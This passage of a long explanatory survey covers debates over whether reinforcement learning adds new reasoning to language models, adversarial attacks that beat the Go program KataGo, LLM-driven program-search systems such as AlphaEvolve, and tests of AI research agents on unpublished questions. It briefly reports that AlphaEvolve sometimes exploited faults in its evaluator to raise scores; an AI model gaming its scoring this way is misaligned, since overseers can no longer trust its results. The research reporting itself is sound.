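| Base model | 64.5 | 83.8 | 90.8 | 94.0 | 96.2 |
| After GRPO | 77.5 | 84.6 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 93.0 |

A model can reach the right answer through a faulty argument, so a high pass@k does not prove that it reasoned correctly. A measured pass@k of zero also does not prove that the model cannot solve the problem, because a model with a 1 per cent success rate has about an 8 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row.

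A language model can in principle write any text, so with unlimited attempts it would solve every problem. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that even choosing tokens at random would eventually work. The dispute is therefore about what a model can solve in a practical number of attempts.

### Evidence that the base model already had the solutions

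Yue and colleagues made the sceptical case that started much of this debate. They compared base models with versions trained with RLVR, using Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. On mathematics tests, the trained versions did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems at k = 128.

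Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems the models had solved. The base model gave at least one sound argument for 24 of the 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. They saw the same crossover in coding, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but that current methods do not add new ones.

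In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues identified 29 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got right only after training. The base model had failed them when it always chose the most probable next token, but it solved all 29 when it sampled 64 answers to each problem.

The test was undemanding, because the base model's sampled answers were correct 23.5 per cent of the time on average. The result shows that training fixed failures on problems the base model could already solve in a few attempts, but leaves open how much training could help with problems it almost never solves.

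Some of the improvement in such experiments is in how answers are formatted. In another model that Du and colleagues trained, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0 to 17.5 per cent, while the share that were correct in any format changed much less. But when they restarted training and continued for 2,000 steps, the share correct in any format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, so longer training also improved the answers' content.

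### Evidence of new solutions

In May 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported that longer training could take a model beyond what its base model could do. Using a method they called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), they trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, and took several measures against entropy collapse. They reported that the trained model succeeded on some tasks where the base model had failed in every attempt, and that it improved most where the base model had been weakest.

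Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, gave these models more attempts, from 1,024 to 16,384 per question depending on the test. Of 3,404 questions, the base model and a later ProRL model both solved 2,388. The ProRL model solved 48 that the base model did not, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Luck affects which model finds a rare answer, but luck alone would produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses.

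The results varied greatly by task. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, the base model solved 12 per cent of the questions in one attempt and the trained model solved 96 per cent, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, the base model solved 4 per cent in one attempt and the trained model 28 per cent, but within 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40 per cent and the trained model only 30 per cent. On a planning puzzle called boxnet and two other tasks, the first ProRL model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested. Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics.

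Wu and colleagues also compared RLVR with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. Both methods started from the same model and used the same problems. On Minerva, RLVR scored higher with one attempt (40.8 per cent against 36.0), but supervised training scored higher with 256 attempts (66.9 per cent against 55.2). A model can learn something from a worked solution that its own attempts would almost never produce.

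Chen and colleagues followed individual problems through training to find gains that an average might hide. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs (passes through the training problems), with eight attempts per problem in each epoch. Across three separate tests with 976 problems in all, the base model had failed all 256 attempts on 265 problems. After two epochs, the model solved 70 of those 265 at least once in 256 attempts. After 20 epochs, it solved only 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

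Many of the gains could be due to chance. If a model's success rate on a problem stays the same and two sets of 256 attempts contain one correct answer between them, that answer is equally likely to be in either set. If they contain five, the chance that all five are in the second set is only about 3 per cent. Of the 70 problems gained after two epochs, 27 had at least two correct answers, but only three had five or more. Among 265 problems, a few results like these could occur by luck.

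Some of the problems gained may also be ones where the model only learned to present its answer properly. The same paper's main comparison accepts a correct answer in any boxed expression, and the base model's pass@256 on OlympiadBench there leaves about 145 problems unsolved. In the experiment that followed individual problems, the count was 193, possibly because answers were graded more strictly.

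A second experiment gives better evidence. Chen and colleagues argue that most RLVR updates cannot raise pass@256. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 1, but further training on it still concentrates probability on a few answers. When they updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. These updates worked by making the wrong answers less likely, since there were no correct answers to reinforce.

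In one experiment, problems with no successes got the most weight, those with one, two or three got less, and the rest got none. This raised single-attempt accuracy on OlympiadBench from 28.5 to 37.1 per cent and left pass@256 unchanged at 78.5 per cent, whereas a simple standard method lowered pass@256 to 68.7 per cent. On AIME 2025, the weighting raised pass@256 from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, which is three more problems out of 30. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences are uncertain. Still, the loss of old solutions seems to result largely from how RLVR distributes its updates, which developers can change.

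### Curricula

A curriculum can help a model obtain rewards on hard problems by starting with problems it sometimes solves and moving to harder ones as it improves. If practice on related problems raises the success rate on a hard one from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one correct answer in a group of 16 attempts rises from 1.6 to 56 per cent.

In June 2026, Cai and colleagues tested a curriculum on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model took to solve them once. They then chose about 20 that the model solved rarely or not at all, and trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to them. Next, they ran GRPO on a range of problems, chosen so that enough of them would produce rewards. They repeated this cycle three times.

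On two AIME tests and a set of 500 other mathematics problems, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which a base model failed to solve a problem in 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these, and there were only 38 cases in which a model could no longer solve a problem it had been able to solve before.

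Because the models also had the teacher's solutions, these results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek reported as scoring 86 per cent on AIME 2024 when it released the model in 2025. In the tests by Cai and colleagues, it started at 0 per cent with one attempt and 16.7 per cent with 256. The test conditions probably hid much of what it could do, perhaps by cutting off long answers, so some of the 226 gains may reflect abilities the models already had.

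### New procedures from familiar steps

With most language models, nobody knows exactly what the training data contained, so it is hard to tell whether a solution is new. To avoid this problem, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language whose rules let it replace certain strings with a single symbol. For example, if ae can become c and bc can become a, then bae becomes bc and finally a. The task was to reduce a long string to one symbol within 256 tokens.

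The problems had five levels of difficulty. At level 1, the ordinary steps fit within the token limit. Level 2 exceeded the limit by one step, level 3 by two, and levels 4 and 5 by more. To solve the harder problems, the model had to combine steps, for example by replacing bae directly with a.

The base model solved none of the 32 test problems at levels 4 and 5, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at both levels within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on levels 1 to 3. Most of the training problems were at level 1, where ordinary steps could already earn a reward, so the model had successes to learn from.

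The researchers knew every rule, so they could check each step the model took. Training first made the model better at single steps. Later it began to combine them, and after about 12,500 iterations it used combined steps more often than single ones. It also reused the same combinations on different problems.

They compared this with a simpler method that keeps successful attempts and trains the model to imitate them in full. It improved faster at first but then stalled. A successful attempt can include an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and the model learns to imitate that step too. GRPO also uses failed attempts, so it makes a step less likely if the step appears more often in failed attempts than in successful ones.

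Combined steps became common only if the base model's earlier training data had often shown several shortening steps in a row. Data with the same proportion of shortening steps, but fewer of them in a row, was not enough.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, on simplifying logic circuits. They taught it to remove one logic gate at a time and then applied GRPO. At the four levels where removing one gate at a time would exceed the token limit, the model then solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems within 16 attempts. Before GRPO, it had rarely solved such problems even in 1,024 attempts. It also used a shortcut that its training had never required, and correctly simplified seven of the nine circuits on which they tested this.

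These tasks are artificial, and the token limit put many of the problems out of the base model's reach. But the base model's answers contained almost no complete solutions, so making its existing solutions more likely cannot explain the improvement. Much of the dispute about RLVR is over whether a new combination of known steps counts as a new ability. A strict enough standard would exclude every mathematical proof, because all proofs combine accepted rules.

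In July 2026 Tang and colleagues reported how these changes developed in a much larger model. They used RLVR to train a base model with a trillion weights on mathematics problems, without human-written solutions. Its pass@1024, the share of test problems it solved within 1,024 attempts, rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. After 3,600 steps, pass@1 was 89.1 per cent on AIME 2024 and 83.3 per cent on AIME 2025. Tang and colleagues interpret this pattern as discovery followed by refinement. The smaller model that Chen and colleagues studied also made most of its gains early, but later lost many of them.

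Tang and colleagues go further and describe the knowledge from a model's original training as a rigid upper bound on what reinforcement learning can achieve. The plateau does not establish this, because pass@1024 can also level off when few unsolved problems remain in the test, or when the training problems have become too easy to teach the model anything new. They themselves recommend making the training problems harder as the model improves.

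### Superhuman Go programs that still lose

In self-play, a policy generates its own training data. A Go program that learns by playing against itself practises only the kinds of position that arise in its own games. Programs trained this way have been stronger than any human player since 2017.

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues began training opponents solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest of these programs, while keeping KataGo's weights fixed. By early 2023, an opponent was winning more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played badly by ordinary standards. It had found a kind of position in which KataGo misjudges the safety of a large group of stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, studied the weakness and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help.

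KataGo had played millions of games against itself without correcting this mistake. If such positions hardly ever arise in self-play, misjudging them barely affects the program's results, so training has little signal to correct the mistake. The program's record against other strong players did not reveal the weakness either, because they did not steer games into these positions. A policy can therefore be very strong without having reached a global optimum.

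KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others by training new opponents against each program. The new opponents won 91 per cent of games against the version of KataGo trained on the added positions, 81 per cent against a version that had gone through nine rounds of training against successive attackers, and 78 per cent against a program with a different type of neural network.

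Some of the repairs stopped the original attacks. But most of the new attacks that worked reliably exploited variations of the same weakness, so the programs had learned to handle particular examples of it without learning to judge such positions in general.

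## AI systems that search for better programs

KataGo's training changed the weights of a neural network. Another kind of search has a language model repeatedly rewrite a computer program to raise the program's score, usually without changing the model's weights. The neighbourhood is then the set of programs the model is likely to write next, so the search can get stuck when the model is unlikely to write a better one.

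### How the search works

The search needs a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and scores the result. Each round has four steps:

1. The system selects one or more of the programs found so far, usually favouring those with high scores.
2. It puts them into a prompt, often with their scores and some advice from the user, and asks the language model for a better version.
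3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. The system stores the new program, and the best programs become material for later rounds.

Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, the best-known early system of this kind, in 2023 and its successor AlphaEvolve in 2025. According to *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), FunSearch changed a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a language model, while AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. Other groups have since built open-source versions, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

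Searching over programs can avoid local optima that would trap a direct search. Suppose the task is to draw as many links as possible between 50 points without creating a triangle or a loop of four links. A direct search adds or removes one link at a time, and it can get stuck at any of a vast number of irregular networks. The best network, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has 175 links and a very regular structure, so a short program can generate it. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that few of the irregular networks can be generated by a simple program, so a search over programs would be less likely to get stuck at one.

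However, calling a language model takes far longer than changing one link, so AlphaEvolve often evolves programs that carry out a search themselves. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best solution found so far, and is scored on the solution it reaches. One call to the language model can lead to millions of quick trials. Programs that search widely tend to do best early on and to be overtaken later by programs that make fine adjustments.

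### Why these systems keep inferior programs

Suppose a search on the line of thirteen positions holds two solutions, one at position 2 with a height of 5 and one at position 7 with a height of 3. If it kept only the higher solution, it would discard the one from which it could climb to the peak of 9. Similarly, a program that uses a promising new method may score badly until someone has refined it.

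One way to protect such programs is to divide the population into islands that evolve separately. FunSearch periodically clears the weakest islands and restarts them with programs from the others. Some systems also copy each island's best programs to a neighbouring island at intervals. Frequent copying spreads good ideas quickly but makes the islands more alike.

Another way to avoid getting stuck is to keep an archive of programs sorted by features other than the score. A method called MAP-Elites divides the possible programs into cells by features such as length or running time, and keeps the best program found in each cell. A long program then competes only with other long programs.

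Islands do not guarantee success. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set (a set of grid points with no three on a line) of 512 points, when the largest known had 496. But Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, report that only 4 of 140 runs found a set that large. The other 136 ended below a score that the same system could reach. At that rate, it would take 159 runs to have a 99 per cent chance of at least one success.

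The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, searches for better coding agents and keeps an archive of them. It starts with one agent, which consists of a language model and the software that lets the model read files, edit them and run tests. The agent rewrites this software to produce a new agent, while the model's weights stay the same. The system tests each new agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and adds the agent to the archive if it can still edit code. Any agent in the archive can become a parent, but those with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be chosen.

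Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. A version that lacked the archive and always modified its latest agent improved much less. One harmful change could leave that agent worse at making the next change, and the system had no earlier agent to return to. In the full system, some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents. A search that accepted only improvements would have rejected them.

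### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. Most involved finding an object, such as a set of points or a function, that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved on it on several. On others it fell short of results mathematicians had already published.

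One shortfall shows how much it can help to know that a better solution exists. The problem is to find the smallest possible Nikodym set in a finite version of the plane with q² points, where q is the square of a prime number. A set of points is a Nikodym set if every point in the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Mathematicians knew how to build one that leaves out about q^(3/2) points.

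AlphaEvolve at first found only sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then ran the search again and added to the prompt that leaving out q^(3/2) points was possible. If q is 10,201, the square of 101, then q^(3/2) is about 1.03 million, while q log q is about 94,000. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and it eventually matched the known result.

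The hint gave the size of a better solution but not how to construct it. Such a hint would be of little use to the hill climber at position 2. A language model can do more with it, because the model may infer from the formula which kinds of construction to try, or even recall a published one from its training data. In the first experiment, nothing in the scores had shown that the search had stopped too early.

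Mathematicians can also improve on the result where the program stops. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve built Nikodym sets from complicated surfaces. The researchers adapted the idea by hand, using simpler surfaces and some randomness, and obtained a set smaller than AlphaEvolve's or any previously known.

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve works best when the score changes smoothly and sometimes struggles when it does not. One problem is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. If the score is the number of touching pairs, moving two cylinders closer together has no effect until they meet, so the search is on a plateau. A score based on the distances between cylinders improves with each small movement closer, and the search was faster and more successful when it used this score.

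The choice of language model also affects the results. On an easy problem about functions, the cheapest way to beat the published result was to run a small model many times, for a total of a few dollars. On Nikodym sets, the small model never found the most elaborate constructions. Yet searches that used only the strongest models sometimes did worse than those that occasionally used a weaker one. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's proposals, though usually worse, added variety.

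Expert advice almost always improved AlphaEvolve's results. But the system tended to keep to the general idea of the advice and get as much as it could out of it, so poor advice could presumably limit a search. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

### When a model's own programs mislead it

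The second step of the loop shows the model its own earlier programs, and this can make the best program harder to find. Lu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents*, compare the chance that a model writes the optimal program after seeing its earlier attempts with the chance that it does so when asked afresh. The first chance divided by the second equals

P(earlier attempts | task and optimal program) / P(earlier attempts | task).

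The top line is the probability that the model would produce those attempts if it were given the optimal program, and the bottom line is the probability if it were given only the task.

For example, suppose a model writes the optimal program once in 1,000 fresh attempts. Its earlier attempts contain a mistaken idea, which it would produce 40 per cent of the time when given the task alone but only 4 per cent of the time when also shown the optimal program. The ratio is 0.1, so seeing those attempts lowers its chance of writing the optimal program to one in 10,000. If the model then repeats the mistake, the prompt fills with more examples of it. But if the earlier attempts contain a useful step towards the optimal program, the ratio is above 1 and seeing them raises its chance.

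The equation also assumes that the model's probabilities are consistent whatever order the texts come in, which is only roughly true of real models. It cannot predict whether the ratio will be above or below 1 for a particular task, so finding out takes experiments.

Lu and colleagues used a task from chip design, in which software arranges a chip's components to keep the wires short without too much overlap. The language model had to write the rule that sets the size of the software's steps. They used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to compare fresh sampling with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 16 chips. When each method had 16 attempts per chip, fresh sampling beat OpenEvolve on nine chips and did worse on seven. It beat ShinkaEvolve on eleven. With only one attempt, OpenEvolve did better than fresh sampling on average.

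The comparison with OpenEvolve is close to a tie, so it gives little evidence that the earlier programs did harm, but it does show that they brought no clear benefit over 16 attempts. In tests on four programs for graphics processors, with 64 attempts each, OpenEvolve produced faster code than fresh sampling on two and slower code on the other two.

The problem persisted with a larger model. Sampling GPT-5.5 directly gave wires 1.6 per cent shorter on average than the software's standard settings. Codex, a coding agent that used the same model and revised its own candidates, gave wires 9 per cent longer than the standard settings. Most of that increase came from two of the 16 chips, but direct sampling did better than Codex on 12 of the 16.

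The model's written reasoning shows how an error can persist. In one OpenEvolve run, the components still overlapped too much, and the model wrote that the steps were too large. It added a rule that shrank them by a further 5 per cent each time. After 100 steps, they were at about 0.4 per cent of their original size, compared with 61 per cent under the usual schedule, so the components hardly moved and the overlap remained. The model then gave the remaining overlap as a reason to shrink the steps even faster. The same model wrote a rule that worked when it was sampled afresh.

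Lu and colleagues address this by training the model on its best and most varied programs instead of only showing them to it. In a comparison on four chips, with 64 attempts for each method, their wires were 0.3 to 1.3 per cent shorter than OpenEvolve's. Training changes which programs the model is likely to write, and so changes the neighbourhood it searches.

### Changing the search when it stalls

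Other systems keep the model fixed and change how they use it. *AdaEvolve* (Cemri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that measures how much each island has improved recently. It gives more computation to the islands that contribute most to overall progress and creates a new island when all of them stall. It can also use a second language model to study the failed attempts and suggest a different approach, which the system adds to later prompts.

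Many of these systems are tested on the problem of placing 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlap, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best known sum is about 2.636. In one run, AdaEvolve reached 2.5414 after seven rounds and then made no progress until round 15. The second model suggested using a standard numerical optimiser to adjust the positions, and the sum rose to 2.6095 in the next round. By round 65 it had reached 2.636.

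Five rows of five circles with a radius of 0.1, plus a small circle in one of the gaps, give exactly 2.5414. OpenEvolve stopped at about 2.541 in all three of its runs with Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's strongest models at the time. This arrangement therefore seems easy for such searches to find and hard for them to leave.

Cemri and colleagues also removed parts of AdaEvolve one at a time. Removing the suggestions caused the largest drop, lowering the average total over three runs from 2.629 to 2.521. On a second task, writing a filter for a noisy signal, it lowered the score from 0.718 to 0.548. This second drop is probably somewhat overstated, because another table in the paper gives 0.718 as the full system's best score and 0.698 as its average.

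The evidence is weaker for another part of AdaEvolve, which is meant to make each island explore more when it stalls. The probability of exploring can range from 10 to 70 per cent, but by the published formula, an island that improved by 10 per cent in every round would still explore about 65 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced this feature with a fixed probability of 30 per cent, the result fell to 2.591. That fall may show only that more exploration is better, whether or not the amount responds to progress.

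*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal et al., 2026) lets a language model rewrite the search strategy as well as the programs. The strategy determines which earlier programs go into the prompt and whether to request a small refinement or a new design. EvoX uses a strategy for a tenth of its budget, then measures the improvement. If there was too little, it writes a new strategy but keeps all the programs found so far.

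On the signal task, EvoX began by choosing earlier programs at random and stalled. It then refined only the best program, which did not help because that program's method was too simple. Its third strategy combined programs with different strengths, such as one that gave a smooth signal and one that responded quickly. This raised the score by 0.119, the biggest gain of the run. EvoX later switched to bolder redesigns and then to small adjustments. Its final score was 34 per cent higher than that of a search that used only the first strategy.

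EvoX still got stuck at times. One problem is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. With GPT-5, EvoX's best result was 0.0339, below the 0.0365 that AlphaEvolve had already reached. Liu and colleagues attribute this to some runs settling early on a strong local optimum. EvoX did reach 0.0365 when it used Gemini 3 Pro instead.

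SeaEvo (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a written description of the strategy behind each program. It groups programs with similar descriptions, so that many versions of one idea do not look like different ideas. Every ten rounds, a language model reviews the groups and lists which ideas are still improving, which have stopped and which the search has hardly tried. Later prompts include this list. SeaEvo can be added to an existing system such as OpenEvolve or ShinkaEvolve.

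On four problems from computer systems research, SeaEvo improved the average score of those two systems by 20.6 per cent. One exceptional run accounts for much of this gain. On a problem called Prism, ShinkaEvolve averaged 26.3 alone and 43.6 with SeaEvo, but one of the three SeaEvo runs scored 78.0 and the other two averaged about 26.4. If that run had matched their average, the overall improvement would have been about 12 per cent. The run may still be the most interesting result, because it found a much better solution than the others did.

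All three remedies gave similar results on the circle problem. The table shows the average total over three runs:

| Remedy | Response to a stall | Compared with | Without remedy | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | Writes a new search strategy | OpenEvolve, using GPT-5 | 2.531 | 2.632 |
| AdaEvolve | Shifts computation, adds islands and suggests a new approach | OpenEvolve, using GPT-5 | 2.531 | 2.629 |
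| SeaEvo | Steers away from ideas that have stopped improving | ShinkaEvolve, using Gemini 3 Flash | 2.520 | 2.630 |

EvoX and AdaEvolve also did about equally well on Frontier-CS, a set of 172 open-ended programming problems. Their median scores were 75.5 and 75.2 out of 100, compared with 56.4 for OpenEvolve. These results suggest that responding to a stall helps, but they don't show which response works better.

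### An agent that questions the whole approach

Some of the benefit might come simply from asking a language model many times. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) tested this possibility on his own system. One agent follows the scientific method by stating a hypothesis, predicting a score, writing a program, testing it and comparing the result with the prediction. When progress stalls, a second agent, named after the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, challenges an assumption behind the current approach. This second agent does not see the record of earlier experiments, and its prompt includes an idea from an unrelated field, such as how buildings withstand the failure of one part.

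The task was to find short patterns in DNA where particular proteins attach. The system wrote a new algorithm that separated real binding sites from shuffled DNA better than STREME, a standard tool, and ran 11 times as fast.

Smith then removed or changed parts of the system, following a plan he had registered in advance. He compared ten versions with a baseline that only drew separate programs from the same model with the same prompt, and seven failed to beat it. The complete system scored below the baseline and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The Kuhn agent gave no clear advantage over a simple instruction. On data not used in the search, the best program from the loop and the best from separate draws scored within 0.002 of each other.

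Smith concludes that such agents sample and recombine what the model learned in training, and do not reason beyond it. This is a broad conclusion to draw from one task. The most successful version in his experiment was also a loop, but a very simple one whose prompt contained only the problem, the required format and the last attempt. Some feedback therefore seems to have helped, while the longer record and the extra steps did not. That would fit Lu and colleagues' explanation that a prompt full of earlier attempts can hold a model back.

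The result seems to conflict with AdaEvolve's, where suggesting a new approach helped most. This may be because AdaEvolve's second model analyses the failed programs and proposes a specific method to try, whereas Smith's system drew its challenges at random from a prepared list. The comparisons also differ. Cemri and colleagues removed the suggestions altogether, so their experiment cannot show whether a simple instruction to try something different would have worked as well.

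### Scores without a known maximum

All these systems need an evaluator that is practical to run on hundreds or thousands of programs. Peran and colleagues note that most successes so far have been on problems with fast and reliable scoring, such as packing, routing and scheduling. The Darwin Gödel Machine had a slower evaluator, and one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. If each test took months, as in some open-ended research, a search could not try enough programs for islands and archives to help much.

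The evaluator also has to measure the right thing. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited faults in the scoring. For instance, when the evaluator checked a condition only at certain points, a solution could violate it between those points, so the score could rise without the solution being any better.

A flat score can also be misleading, because most of these experiments stop after 50 or 100 rounds, and a slow system can look stuck. In Cemri and colleagues' tests, a competing system called GEPA reached only 2.628 on the circle problem within 100 rounds, but it was still improving and reached 2.636 when they let it run for 150.

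Researchers can measure how far a search falls short when a better solution is already known. On Frontier-CS, a score of 100 is the best known or optimal solution. EvoX's median score was 75.5, so on at least half of the problems it stopped well below a solution that someone had already found.

For many of the mathematical problems, nobody knows what the maximum or minimum is. One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to find a function that makes a certain ratio as small as possible. A simple formula gives 1.5708, which mathematicians once conjectured was the minimum. Others later found a function that gives 1.50992. Before AlphaEvolve's attempt, the strongest proof ruled out only values below 1.28, so there was no way to tell how much room for improvement remained. AlphaEvolve's search produces only examples, so it can't prove that no better function exists.

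Matching results from different systems don't prove that a score is the maximum either. AdaEvolve, EvoX, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA have all reached 2.636 on the circle problem, which may well be the maximum. But OpenEvolve's three runs also matched one another, and their score was only 2.541.

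## Whether AI research agents abandon a failing approach

AlphaEvolve and similar systems get a score for every program they write, but a research agent working on an open question often has no such score. When an experiment gives a weak result, the agent has to judge whether the idea is wrong, the experiment was too small, or the whole approach won't work.

An AI research agent can drop a good idea after one poor test or persist with a bad one. An agent that persists may not have noticed that its approach is failing, or it may have noticed and carried on anyway. More feedback would not help in the second case.

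### Six days on an unpublished question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) introduced a test called a shadow evaluation. The researchers give an agent the central question of a paper that is not yet public, so the agent cannot look up the answer. That paper's authors, who have spent months on the question, then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

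They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about whether changes to a language model's weights can adjust its personality traits separately. The other was about models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data but don't signal when new data make them less accurate. The agent had to design an alarm for this that harmless changes in the data wouldn't trigger and that used some special feature of these models.

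For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for calls to the model, further credit for experiments on graphics processors, and web access. It could check its spending and the time left at any time.

The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the alarm paper 1 out of 6, a strong rejection. They objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow from the experiments, and writing that was hard to understand. The agents had managed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the authors said their own early ideas had resembled the agents' first hypotheses. The agents went wrong when those hypotheses ran into difficulty.

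### Dropped too soon, then kept too long

Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The personality agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. After five hours, a quick test of the first method gave some positive results, and the agent set the other two aside.

The alarm agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, mostly based on small experiments with artificial changes to the data. It then spent the rest of the project on a paper arguing that no such alarm could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this inference "a huge leap".

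A short calculation shows why. Suppose there is an even chance that one of six ideas works, and a small experiment detects a working idea only 30 per cent of the time. After six failures, the chance that one of the discarded ideas works is still

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5),

or about 41 per cent. If the experiments could detect a working idea 90 per cent of the time, the chance would be only 9 per cent.

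After the first day, both agents mainly revised their existing work by rerunning experiments, adding checks and narrowing their claims. No revision of this kind was enough to make either paper acceptable, so each agent was in effect at a local optimum for the kinds of changes it was making. The agents could also have started again, because the software let them hand work to subagents that knew nothing of the earlier attempts. They often used subagents for other purposes but rarely for this one.

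Lack of resources does not explain this. The personality agent spent just over a third of its API credit and the alarm agent about 40 per cent. Both had finished before the original five-day deadline, so Kirgis and colleagues gave them a sixth day. The personality agent used it for one last attempt, a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed.

### Noticing without acting

The agents had plenty of warning that their papers were weak. Each could send its draft to a reviewer, a subagent that saw only the paper and graded it by the conference's rules. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and many of its objections matched those of the human experts. It pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed measures did not show that no useful measure existed, which was also Nguyen's main complaint. The alarm agent responded to such criticism by adding qualifications but kept the same approach.

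The agents seem to have failed to act on a known problem, but the warning was weaker than it might appear. The reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject", which suggests a paper is close to acceptable, while the experts rejected both papers outright. An outside reviewing tool also recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

We also don't know whether the reviewer would have accepted a good paper. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right about them. An agent couldn't use such a reviewer to tell a failing approach from a promising one.

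The task design may also have pushed the alarm agent towards writing up a negative result, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not simply report that they had failed.

After seeing agents settle too early in pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues added a rule that an agent could not begin writing for 48 hours unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough. Both agents still committed too soon. The researchers disagree about whether the cause is a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to stick to one view.

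In a repeat of the alarm experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software Codex, used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money moving between hypotheses before it began testing a candidate on a larger scale. The result was again a negative finding based on experiments that were too small, although this agent did find a real dataset to work with.

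Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the second run reproduced nearly all the failures of the first. It clearly reproduced the poor outcome, but it is weaker evidence of early commitment, because this agent kept changing hypotheses until it had too few resources left to test one properly.

Two research questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and had already answered the questions themselves, so they may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers. Some of the researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the main objection to the alarm paper, that six failures cannot prove that something is impossible, does not depend on anyone's taste.

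The results may also soon be out of date. The researchers could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research. They plan further runs on more papers, using models that include Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.

### When an agent's own notes hold it back

An agent that works for days builds up a record of what it has tried. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested whether that record helps or harms the agent. They ran each of seven models three times on each of 36 tasks, such as speeding up a sorting program or fine-tuning a small model, for 756 runs in all. Each task came with a working but mediocre starting program, a time limit of 2 to 12 hours, and an evaluator that scored the result from 0 to 1.

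To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers took runs that were about halfway through and continued each in two ways from the same program. In one, the agent kept its conversation history, its notes and the comments in its code. In the other, a fresh agent received the program with all of these removed. They compared the next version each agent produced on 32 of the tasks.

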